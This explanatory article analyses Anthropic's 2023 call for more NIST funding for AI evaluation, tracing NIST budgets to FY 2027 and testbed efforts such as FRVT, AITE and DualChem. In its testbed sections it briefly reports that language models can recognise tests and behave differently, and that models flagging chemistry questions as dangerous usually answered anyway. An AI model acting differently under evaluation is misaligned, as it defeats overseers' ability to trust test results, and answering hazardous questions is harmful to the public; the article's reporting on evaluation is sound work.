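# Anthropic's "An AI Policy Tool for Today: Ambitiously Invest in NIST" (2023)

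## What Anthropic argued in April 2023

In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a short blog post published on 20 April, Anthropic urged the US Congress to spend more on measuring what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. The money would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. In an accompanying policy memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), Anthropic asked for $15 million and 22 staff positions more than NIST's AI programmes had in fiscal year (FY) 2023, which ended on 30 September 2023. It addressed the memo to the House and Senate subcommittees that draft NIST's annual funding.

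The funding Anthropic requested was small by federal standards. The paper's argument is still relevant, partly because the government announced an AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023, and partly because people still dispute the central claim that a government cannot regulate AI well until somebody can measure it.

### NIST and the federal budget

According to NIST (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because second-rate measurement infrastructure was holding American industry back against Britain and Germany. It is now part of the Department of Commerce. The engineers' association IEEE, in *NIST*, describes it as a non-regulatory agency that does not enforce standards. A company that ignores a NIST standard therefore breaks no law unless another statute or a contract refers to the standard.

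NIST already had a record in AI. *Cold Case* (2019) recounts how researchers built MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, from NIST's files, and how it served as a standard benchmark for more than twenty years. In January 2023, on instructions from Congress, NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. More than 240 interested parties commented on it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. NIST also gave competing companies' systems the same tests in its Face Recognition Vendor Test.

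NIST gets its money from Congress. The President sends Congress a budget request, which the Congressional Research Service says is not legally binding. Officials then defend the request at hearings. Congress decides by passing an appropriation, a law that provides money for a fiscal year. An authorization is a different kind of law, which can establish a programme and set a spending level without providing any money.

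The gap between what Congress authorizes and what it appropriates can be wide. NIST had $1.230 billion in FY 2022, and the President requested $1.468 billion for FY 2023, according to *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Sargent, 2022). The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chipmaking and research, authorized growth to $2.283 billion by FY 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because Congress had already authorized generous funding, anyone who wanted NIST to do more in 2023 had to win an appropriation.

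### A "shovel ready" idea

Anthropic timed the post to the FY 2024 budget process. On 18 April 2023, a House appropriations subcommittee heard Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on her department's budget request (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriations CJS Sbcmt Hrg on FY2024 Budget Request*, 2023). Two days later, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the support from both parties at the hearing for American leadership in critical technologies, and that funding NIST was one of the best ways to act on that support. The total request for NIST was $1.6 billion, according to AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards*. The $15 million Anthropic proposed is about one per cent of that.

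Anthropic acknowledged that three broader proposals then under discussion had merit: new federal agencies to regulate AI, multinational legislation with mandatory requirements, and a temporary pause in AI development, which researchers had called for. It presented its own proposal as simpler and "shovel ready".

"Shovel-ready" is American budget slang for a construction project whose plans are finished, so digging can start when the money arrives. The term suited NIST, which already existed, employed people who measured AI systems, and needed an appropriation from Congress anyway. A new regulator would need a statute, and a pause would need either every leading company's agreement or some way to force them. "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild," Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told VentureBeat the next day.

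But "shovel ready" describes the funding route better than it describes the work. By Anthropic's own account, nobody had yet agreed on methods for assessing large models, so NIST would have had to invent much of what it was going to build. Clark had better reason to use the term in a 2023 forum comment about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, because developers already knew how to do that.

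### The argument, step by step

Anthropic began by claiming that developers do not know in advance what their models will do. It cited a paper by its own staff, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The paper discusses large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. A model's average error in predicting text does fall predictably, along a smooth curve, as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The curve is regular enough for a company to use it to plan an investment.

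Particular abilities can be harder to predict than overall performance because they can improve abruptly as models grow. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On a language understanding test where guessing would score 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at the smaller sizes and 60% at its full 280 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues compared this with the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to forecast than a given day.

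How sudden such a jump looks depends partly on the scoring. A sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure, so a model could be improving steadily while its score stays near zero. A developer who watches only the final score would still be surprised by the jump. The paper claimed only that abrupt jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare, based on experience it described as anecdotal.

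Language models can also behave unexpectedly because users can type anything. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a game built on GPT-3, had adapted the model for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject. Anthropic wrote that some risks come to light only after release, because some behaviour stays unknown until a person happens to ask for it.

AI systems have to be tested, but Anthropic argued that the field had no widely agreed methods for doing so. Individual evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or what harm it may cause) did exist, and Anthropic wanted NIST to catalogue them and check their scientific validity, including whether technical choices in running a test change the result. That June, Anthropic (2023) repeated the complaint to another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, saying that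 no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced systems.

Anthropic called the ability to measure AI systems "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation", because nobody can hold a system to a safety threshold without a way to tell whether the system meets it. It considered NIST the natural home for this work because the agency had more than a century's experience of building measurement infrastructure. But NIST lacked resources. Anthropic had reviewed past budget documents and found that the agency's funding and staffing for AI had stagnated. It argued that more of both would let NIST build up AI assurance, meaning the tests, standards and certificates that give outsiders grounds to trust an AI system, and a testbed, a shared facility for running the same tests on different developers' language models.

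Anthropic expected five benefits:

- Rigorous testing would identify risks, and let developers reduce them, before systems reached the public.
- People would trust AI systems more if an independent third party had validated them.
- The government would gain confidence that advanced systems are safe for the public.
- Developers would innovate as they competed to improve on the state of the art.
- A market for certifying systems would grow up, with incentives for developers to take part.

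These claims are not equally well supported. Early testing improves safety only if the developer acts on a bad result, and NIST cannot order it to. Public trust and government confidence are worth having if the tests catch the dangerous behaviour; otherwise, people will trust systems that they should not. MNIST is a mixed precedent for innovation. It helped computer vision progress in the 1990s, as Anthropic pointed out. But hundreds of publications then reported better and better results on the same 10,000 test digits, and *Cold Case* opens with the worry that researchers had fitted their methods to those digits.

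### Where the idea came from

Clark had set out a much larger version of the proposal two years earlier with Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Whittlestone and Clark observed that AI kept catching governments off guard. Governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but for AI they convened experts now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI, by gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it, by repeating those measurements to detect changes. This would cover harmful bias in deployed systems, progress on research benchmarks, the computing power used for large models, and the spread of AI through the economy. They argued that a government with this information could regulate faster and could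 sometimes step in earlier with something lighter than regulation.

They also thought the government should own the core of this work, even if universities or companies carried out parts of it. Doing it in-house would train public servants who understand the technology and make the state less dependent on outsiders. As a modest version, they suggested extra projects for teams in existing agencies that already did similar work. The 2023 request is roughly that version, with NIST as the agency.

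The memo omits Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 idea of tracking computing power and who controls it. They also wanted governments to test products that any customer could buy, and expressly disclaimed privileged access to companies' internal work. The 2023 testbed was supposed to help developers catch risks before release, so companies would have to submit unreleased models voluntarily. Anthropic did not address, in either the post or the memo, Whittlestone and Clark's warning about a "natural failure mode" in which a measurement body has no real connection to the officials who make policy.

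The 2022 paper on surprising abilities, which Clark said he and Deep Ganguli had "basically co-wrote", came between the two. Ganguli and colleagues recommended that governments support measuring and monitoring deployed systems and help an auditing field grow. They also raised the possibility of turning voluntary good practice into standards and legislation.

In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) asked the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2022 to fund the CHIPS and Science Act in full and to pay for testbeds, datasets and evaluations, with an expanded role for NIST. He compared AI assurance to the product safety standards that let people trust cars, food and drugs. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is, because those standards are backed by regulators who can order a recall or refuse an approval, and NIST can do neither.

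### Whether rules have to wait

Anthropic's argument is vulnerable where it calls measurement a "prerequisite" for regulation. Hardly anyone would deny that measurement helps, but the claim that it must come first is a separate one, and it is convenient for an industry that would like rules to come later. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to play down the urgency and delay regulation. Like Anthropic, they want better evidence, but they argue that the first rules should be ones that produce it, and they list 15 regulatory goals to that end.

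*The Closing Window* (2026) takes a similar position. It accepts that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, but still treats mandatory reporting of developers' AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with whistleblower protection, as a minimum.

Anthropic's premise seems right about laws that bar models above some level of danger, because those laws need an agreed way to establish the level. Whittlestone and Clark had made that case about the European Union's proposed AI regulation, which required conformity assessments for high-risk systems. They feared that without clear baseline standards, industry would end up able to "mark their own work". The premise seems wrong about other rules, such as a duty to report accidents or a law that protects employees who warn the government. Neither needs a benchmark, so Congress could have passed either in 2023 without any advance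 in the science of evaluation.

Anthropic did not ask anyone to delay regulation. It said that measurement was not a panacea and that the funding would complement other policies. It favoured a "portfolio approach" that combined evaluation with internal controls at the developers, regular independent audits, and regulation. On the text alone, that answers the charge of stalling. A hurried legislator might still have concluded that regulation could wait, because the post sets one cheap, ready idea beside three difficult ones and describes it as a precondition of regulating well. That is a worry about how people might use the argument, not evidence that anyone delayed a rule because of it. Anthropic later supported mandatory testing. According to Peter Wildeford's summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), in March 2025 the company wanted the government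 to require testing before deployment once models reached ASL-3, a threshold in its own safety policy.

### A developer that asks for tests

Clark conceded to VentureBeat that it was "a little weird" for a company like Anthropic to propose such things, and took this as a sign of how little time was left to deal with the risks. His main defence was that if Congress didn't fund NIST, industry alone would do the measuring, because it had the money. With funding, evaluation would happen in a place that brings government, universities and companies together. He described the dominance of AI research by a few private companies as "industrial capture".

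He also called the memo an experiment, published to see how Washington and others would react. It seems to have drawn little reaction in print. VentureBeat and AI Business covered the request in 2023, but neither quoted anyone outside Anthropic on its merits. The closest thing to a rebuttal came out nine days before the post, in a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. The report, *2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), had a chapter on moving beyond audits. According to a summary of AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), it objected that voluntary frameworks and regulations were rapidly adopting an audit-centred approach while serious concerns about that approach remained unresolved.

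Anthropic did stand to gain. Clark acknowledged one advantage in his forum comment, saying he expected policymakers to give more weight to laboratories that had "showed up" for them before it was strategic to do so. He also said he expected private laboratories and universities to do much of the research on evaluations, while NIST would standardise some of the results and circulate them through government. A test developed inside Anthropic could therefore become the national standard, and its rivals would then have to take a test that Anthropic already knew how to pass.

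None of this refutes the case for public money. Clark makes a good point about the alternative, since companies would have even more say over the tests if they funded all of them than if they supplied some to a public agency. It is harder to judge how independent the money would make NIST. The agency would need enough specialists of its own to reject a bad test from a leading laboratory, and it would still need the laboratories' consent to examine anything unreleased. Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, was still objecting to that sort of dependence in September 2026. In a remark that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage, she called for a structure that can do its job without the industry's permission.

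## The money and staff requested, and what Congress provided

The memo's request for $15 million and 22 positions includes $5 million and roughly 11 positions already in the President's request for FY 2024, so Anthropic was proposing an additional $10 million and about 11 positions. The full $15 million was small compared with NIST's whole budget, but Anthropic expected it to double the staff of NIST's AI programmes.

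The figure of 11 AI positions is an estimate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* requests $20 million and 43 positions for AI, quantum science, biotechnology and advanced communications combined. Each field gets $5 million, so Anthropic presumably reached 11 by taking a quarter of the 43 positions. But the document's staffing list has 18 communications and public safety engineers, 12 biologists and only four computer scientists. If the computer scientists were the AI hires, NIST was requesting about five AI positions, including support staff, and Anthropic was asking for a larger increase over NIST's request than it realised.

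Anthropic argued that NIST should receive more resources to make up for past shortfalls. By its reading of the budget documents, Congress last met NIST's AI request in full in FY 2020. NIST sought $25 million more for AI in FY 2021 but only $5 million more in FY 2024. Staffing levelled off from the start of 2022, and funding stagnated from FY 2022 to FY 2023. Anthropic noted that these figures are approximate because NIST combined AI with other programmes in some years.

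A year earlier, NIST had requested the same $15 million increase for AI, along with 16 positions, in its *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress*. Congress provided only part of the money. Anthropic cited that request as evidence that its own recommendation was ambitious but not unprecedented.

Of the $15 million in its own version, NIST planned to spend $7.5 million on grants and only about $1.4 million on salaries. Anthropic did not break down its $15 million. If NIST had divided it the same way, half would have gone to outside organisations, which would have done less than hiring staff to build the in-house expertise that an independent tester needs.

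### The FY 2023 starting point

The total Anthropic had in mind is hard to determine because NIST's documents give two baselines. The FY 2023 submission lists an AI base of $30.4 million and 22 positions, while NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* lists $35.0 million and 28 positions.

The second pair is the better guide to FY 2023. NIST drew up the first from FY 2022 levels, before Congress had settled the FY 2023 budget. It drew up the second while a stopgap law held the agency at roughly its FY 2023 funding. The difference between the pairs suggests that Congress granted about $5 million of the $15 million NIST had wanted for FY 2023 and six of the 16 positions, though some of the difference may be due to bookkeeping. That fits Anthropic's remark that the request was "partially met" better than the claim that funding had stagnated.

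On that basis, Anthropic's target for FY 2024 was about $50 million and 50 positions. Adding 22 positions would double the staff, as promised, only if the starting number were the older figure of 22. Starting from 28, it would increase the staff by about 79%.

### What happened from FY 2023 to FY 2027

The table shows each year's AI request and the outcome. The last column shows funding for NIST's own research, excluding the local projects that members of Congress add to the agency's budget.

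| Fiscal year | Increase requested for AI | Outcome for AI | NIST research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 million, 16 positions | About $5 million and 6 positions, judging by later baselines | $890.5 million |
| 2024 | $5.0 million, perhaps 5 to 11 positions | Up to $10 million of existing money for the institute | $857.2 million |
| 2025 | $47.7 million, 44 positions | No new money; NIST planned to put $10.0 million of existing funds into AI | $857.2 million |
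| 2026 | None | At least $55 million for AI, including up to $10 million for the institute | $843.9 million |
| 2027 | $16.1 million, 34 positions | House committee bill approved in May 2026 | $725.4 million in the House bill |

Congress cut NIST's total funding from $1,627.3 million to $1,460.0 million, or about 10%, in FY 2024, the first budget that Anthropic had hoped to influence. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the agency's programme office, most of the cut was in construction, where money for local projects fell by $252 million. Research funding fell by much less, $33 million or just under 4%, but that was still more than twice the increase Anthropic had wanted.

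By then the government had announced the AI Safety Institute, and Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. Szakal describes this as "reprogramming", which means moving money an agency already has. NIST had to launch the institute with funds it would otherwise have spent on other research.

For FY 2025, the Biden administration requested an increase of $47.7 million and 44 positions for NIST's AI work, far more than Anthropic had asked for. This would have brought the total to $82.7 million and 72 positions. NIST justified the increase by citing the duties President Biden had given it in Executive Order 14110, his October 2023 order on AI. The justification does not link the increase to Anthropic's memo, and the order is enough to explain a request of that size.

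Congress did not provide the increase. It passed a full-year continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding, and NIST's research money stayed at $857.2 million. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025), the agency planned to spend $10.0 million of this on AI. By May 2025, NIST had also lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff.

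The Trump administration then proposed a much smaller agency. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists AI as a priority but requests no increase for any programme. It would have cut the laboratories by $125.5 million and 556 positions compared with FY 2024, and reduced the agency's total budget to $831.9 million.

Congress refused, and the FY 2026 act that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 gave NIST $1,847.1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Congress set aside at least $55 million of this for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the institute.

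The record total makes NIST's research funding look larger than it was, however. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill presents $1.25 billion of the total as an investment in research fields such as AI and quantum science. Nearly a third of that $1.25 billion was for local projects, which only non-profit bodies can receive, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. That left $843.9 million for NIST's own research. Congress had protected AI within a research budget that was slightly smaller than the year before and about 5% smaller than in FY 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

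In its next request, the administration proposed more money for AI but still proposed cutting NIST overall. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, AI is the only programme that would grow, from $56.0 million and 93 positions to $73.0 million and 127 positions. Quantum science would lose 32% of its funding and biotechnology 35%. All of the AI increase would go to the institute, raising its funding from $11 million to $27 million. NIST promised to publish eight reports on tests of leading AI models in 2027 with the extra money, and four without it.

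A later NIST presentation, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the institute's proposed budget as $28 million. The extra $1 million seems to come from counting the increase from the FY 2026 level, before NIST's adjustment for inflation.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's research $725.4 million. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts that at $119 million below FY 2026 and $4 million below the President's request. With that total, NIST could give the institute its full increase only by cutting other research slightly more than the administration had proposed. In mid-June, Gates and Szakal still listed the House and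 Senate work on the FY 2027 budget as in progress.

### Whether $55 million meets the target

The $55 million for FY 2026 nominally exceeds Anthropic's target of about $50 million, two years late, but inflation removes most of the margin. NIST put the annual cost of a senior scientist at $132,368 in its FY 2024 submission and at $143,913 for the same grade in its FY 2027 submission, a rise of 8.7%. If NIST's other costs rose at the same rate, $50 million in FY 2024 would be equivalent to about $54 million in FY 2027.

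The categories have changed too. NIST now reports AI as a separate line in a reorganised budget, with $51.0 million and 81 positions for FY 2025. The increase that Congress declined to fund that year would have brought the AI staff to only 72, so the new line must include people whom the old one left out. Some of them may have been doing the same work in 2023.

NIST also has more to do with the money. Without the institute's share, Congress guaranteed about $45 million for the rest of NIST's AI work in FY 2026, which is below Anthropic's target. But excluding the institute entirely would be too harsh, since it tests AI models and Anthropic had wanted NIST to do more of that. The fairest reading is that Congress came close to the sum Anthropic wanted, but for a wider set of tasks, and mainly by telling NIST to favour AI over its other research, whereas Anthropic had asked for an addition to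 the agency's budget.

In FY 2025, NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million on its AI line, and its staff did the work of 67 full-time posts, out of 81 listed. The staff losses and the late budget may explain part of these shortfalls. NIST entered FY 2026 with AI money left over, and more money alone would not have filled its empty posts.

### The campaigns for more

On 15 May 2025, Anthropic again asked Congress for more NIST funding, as one of 24 signatories of a letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee, published by the technology policy group Public Knowledge (2025). Most of the others were advocacy groups and research bodies, and Anthropic was the only major developer of AI models to sign. The signatories asked for the full $47.7 million increase from the Biden administration's last request. They noted that the new administration's outline budget did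 not mention NIST's AI work.

The letter repeats the central argument of Anthropic's 2023 post, calling standards and test methods "prerequisites for any effective AI governance framework". The signatories also complain that years of underfunding left NIST's buildings in disrepair. Eight months later, Congress set aside $55 million, well short of the roughly $83 million they wanted. They may have helped protect NIST's AI work from the proposed cuts, but Congress also rejected the cuts to NIST's other research, so the outcome is weak evidence that the letter made a difference.

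On 21 April 2026, a similar coalition of 26 organisations wrote again, asking Congress to raise NIST's AI funding above the FY 2026 level but not naming a sum. Anthropic did not sign the letter, which was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group. Three weeks later, the House committee approved its cut to NIST's research.

In June 2026, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed to establish the institute in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. One member offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it. The $20 million is nearly double the institute's existing $11 million, but less than the $27 million the administration had requested for FY 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The legal status might matter more than the money, because a later administration could more easily close an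 institute that exists only by administrative decision.

On 24 April 2023, four days after Anthropic's post, the British government announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for a taskforce that became the UK's AI Safety Institute later that year. That was more than eight times the increase Anthropic wanted for NIST. Because it was start-up money, it is best compared with several years of American funding. Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million in each of its first three budgets, or at most $30 million in total.

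## The proposed test facility for language models

Anthropic listed seven tasks that a better-funded NIST could take on or expand:

- catalogue the evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that industry and academia already use
- investigate whether those evaluations are scientifically valid
- design new ones that make up for their weaknesses
- develop technical standards for finding vulnerabilities in open-ended systems
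- develop disclosure standards, so that outsiders can see more of how complex AI systems work
- work with allies on international standards
- keep developing and updating the AI Risk Management Framework

Most of the work Anthropic proposed for NIST is research and drafting, but the testbed would require NIST to run a facility and companies to take part. Anthropic wanted it to be "voluntary, centrally run", and to let developers compare their systems with the best available. It based the idea on NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which it considered proof that a testbed can both improve safety and encourage innovation.

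### How NIST tests face recognition

FRVT grew out of the US Defense Department's counterdrug work, which needed someone to evaluate prototypes the government had paid for. AFCEA, a defence technology association, says NIST now keeps an "open door" to vendors worldwide who volunteer their algorithms. Entry is free, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*.

In NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, developers submit their software rather than their own test results. Before submitting, they adapt the software to an interface NIST has published and run it through a validation package (Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*). The common interface lets NIST give every entry the same test. The test has run continuously since 2017. Developers may submit at any time, but at most once every 120 days, and NIST takes entries in the order they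 arrive (Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test*). The 120-day limit slows any attempt to tune an algorithm by repeatedly taking the test.

The photographs come mainly from civil and criminal databases, and developers are not allowed to see them. NIST calls such material "sequestered data". When developers asked even for examples of the image types in the test, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, answered "In short, no". They noted that visa and passport photos roughly follow an international standard, so their properties are widely known.

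NIST measures accuracy, speed, and use of storage and memory, according to ID Tech Wire. It then publishes the results, good or bad, under the developer's name. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) does not allow anonymous entry.

Participation is voluntary, but most of the industry takes part. In 2018 NIST tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers. The main reason seems to be sales. Biometric Update describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and some buyers explicitly require one.

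The 2018 round used more than 30 million photographs of 14.4 million people. Only 0.2% of searches failed to return the matching face, compared with 4% in 2014, according to Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves by a Factor of 20 Since 2014*. Buyers or regulators still relying on the 2014 results would have overestimated the failure rate twentyfold. NIST believes that its tests helped bring about such improvements, though these figures don't establish the cause.

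### Why the design transfers imperfectly

NIST can rank face recognition systems by error rate because two photographs either show the same person or don't. No single error rate covers everything a chatbot's users ask for, such as legal advice, computer code and bedtime stories. Even one answer can be hard to grade. A correct explanation of how to make a toxic compound counts as a success in a chemistry exam but possibly as a failure in a safety test, depending on who is asking.

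Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers may also end up in the text that developers use for training, and a model can then score well by recalling the answers. NIST could keep its questions secret, as it does with its photographs, but it would still have to run the model somewhere. Face recognition companies give NIST their software, but the developer of a leading language model has more to lose by doing that. If NIST instead sent the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could read them. In March 2026 NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined, which makes privacy software, on evaluations that protect the secrets of both the model's developer and the data's owner.

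A language model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise with face-matching software.

### What NIST has done about the seven tasks

NIST started its first relevant programmes in 2024, while carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. On 28 May it launched ARIA, a programme for "sociotechnical" testing, which examines an AI system's effects on people as well as its accuracy. NIST planned test environments for studying the risks and impacts of individual users and collective behaviour. This approach accounts for the open-endedness of these systems better than a copy of FRVT would.

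On 26 July NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, along with draft guidance on keeping people from misusing powerful models for weapons or cyberattacks. Both relate to the vulnerability task. Developers and users can download Dioptra and run it themselves, so it does not compare different companies' models under the same conditions, as a central testbed would.

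NIST has done the most work on validity. In a post on measurement science, it complained that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Anthropic had made much the same point in 2023. In 2026 NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), and took comments until 31 March. In a separate publication, it recommends a family of statistical models for analysing benchmark scores. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators can use these models to quantify the uncertainty in a score more precisely than with the simpler methods they commonly use, if they specify the models correctly.

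Two later drafts deal with questions that a benchmark score leaves open. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, describes a four-stage method for organisations to design tests for their own uses of AI. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for such a method, but doesn't revise that framework. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.

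Disclosure standards have moved more slowly. In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", first versions of standards that it plans to give to a private standards body, which may develop them into voluntary standards. NIST (2025) chose two topics, testing and the documentation of models and datasets. By September 2025 it had released a detailed outline on testing for comment, but the outline on documentation was still "coming soon". A report NIST published in January 2026 still listed transparency about systems and data among the areas that urgently needed standards.

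Work with allies has produced shared advice but is still some way from an international standard. In December 2025 the institute hosted members of an international network of similar government bodies in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which came out of that network in July, refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, then still a draft, for advice on testing AI agents.

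Of the seven tasks, the least progress has been made on cataloguing existing evaluations. It was probably the easiest, but also the one whose results would have gone out of date fastest.

### AITE, the nearest thing to the testbed

In July 2026, more than three years after the memo, NIST launched a programme that closely resembles FRVT. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) tests models that developers submit voluntarily. It uses "blind" data, which the developers have not seen, inside a sequestered environment that NIST controls, to keep test questions out of training data.

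Organizations could take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider would bring an original dataset that nobody else has access to, along with a meaningful task to perform on it, and learn how well the top models do. A model provider would submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and scoring. NIST has few experts in most of the fields where people use AI, but a data provider such as a hospital or physics laboratory could supply both the questions and the knowledge of what counts as a good answer.

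The first three tests all give a model text and an image and ask for an answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes them:

| Field | Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Help control quantum dots, tiny structures that confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Help curate variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognise emergencies and other events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

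Mean squared error penalises large errors more heavily than small ones, and a detection cost function weighs missed events against false alarms. NIST intends to add harder tasks as models improve. The current quantum dot test, for instance, covers only a basic part of tuning, which experts still do largely by intuition and trial and error.

AITE is still very small. At launch it had results from one model, which the overview lists only as "Example Model 1". The evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST's road map (2026) has four phases. In the current phase, NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of further tests and models. It hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically, including some on sensitive government data, but it gives no dates and says the pace will depend on its capacity and on how many people take part.

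This facility takes the form that Anthropic described. It is voluntary and central, the data are secret, every model is scored the same way, and NIST will publish a leaderboard that names the models and states the uncertainty in their scores. Its purpose differs much more from the proposal. Anthropic wanted developers to discover dangerous behaviour before release, but the first three tests measure only whether a model is useful to a physicist, a geneticist or an emergency service. NIST has started with tasks that have right answers, where the FRVT design works well, and has not yet taken on the harder problem of testing for dangerous behaviour. A public leaderboard may also deter companies with unreleased models, the kind Anthropic most wanted NIST to test.

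DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released on 28 October 2026, comes closer to that purpose. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, made it with the institute, which chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), whose title uses the institute's newest name, reports that the benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected questions that are ambiguous because the same process might yield a useful material or a harmful one.

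Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. An accuracy score alone would not have shown this, and might have ranked the most hazardous model first.

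Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company keeps the questions secret because models "overfit" to widely available tests. He also said that Scale could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about. That would get them built quickly, but it would leave NIST relying on a contractor for the expertise that the 22 extra positions Anthropic proposed were supposed to bring in-house.

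### From voluntary tests to a power to block models

In 2023 Anthropic hoped that a market for certification would give developers a reason to submit their models to the testbed, much as contracts give face recognition developers a reason to have their systems tested. It did not ask for a law requiring developers to take part.

By March 2025, Anthropic was prepared to consider a testing requirement. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems for critical national security risks if there was evidence that the systems posed them. It added that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. As in the 2023 paper, measurement would come before rules. The passage is more conditional than Peter Wildeford's summary, which gives a fixed ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic also asked the administration to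 preserve the AI Safety Institute and to have NIST develop national security evaluations.

One of Anthropic's examples was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. It had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Voluntary testing is weak in such cases because a foreign developer has little reason to volunteer for an American test. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to examine these models quickly for itself.

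Anthropic went much further in June 2026 with its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and bring in an independent evaluator. A government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

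The framework also reversed the order of the 2023 argument, in which measurement had to come before rules. Anthropic admitted that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist, but still wanted developers to start using evaluators within six months of a law's passing. The rules would then help create the measurement, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had argued. Anthropic still wanted well-funded teams at NIST, and hoped that a government agency might one day do the evaluators' job itself.

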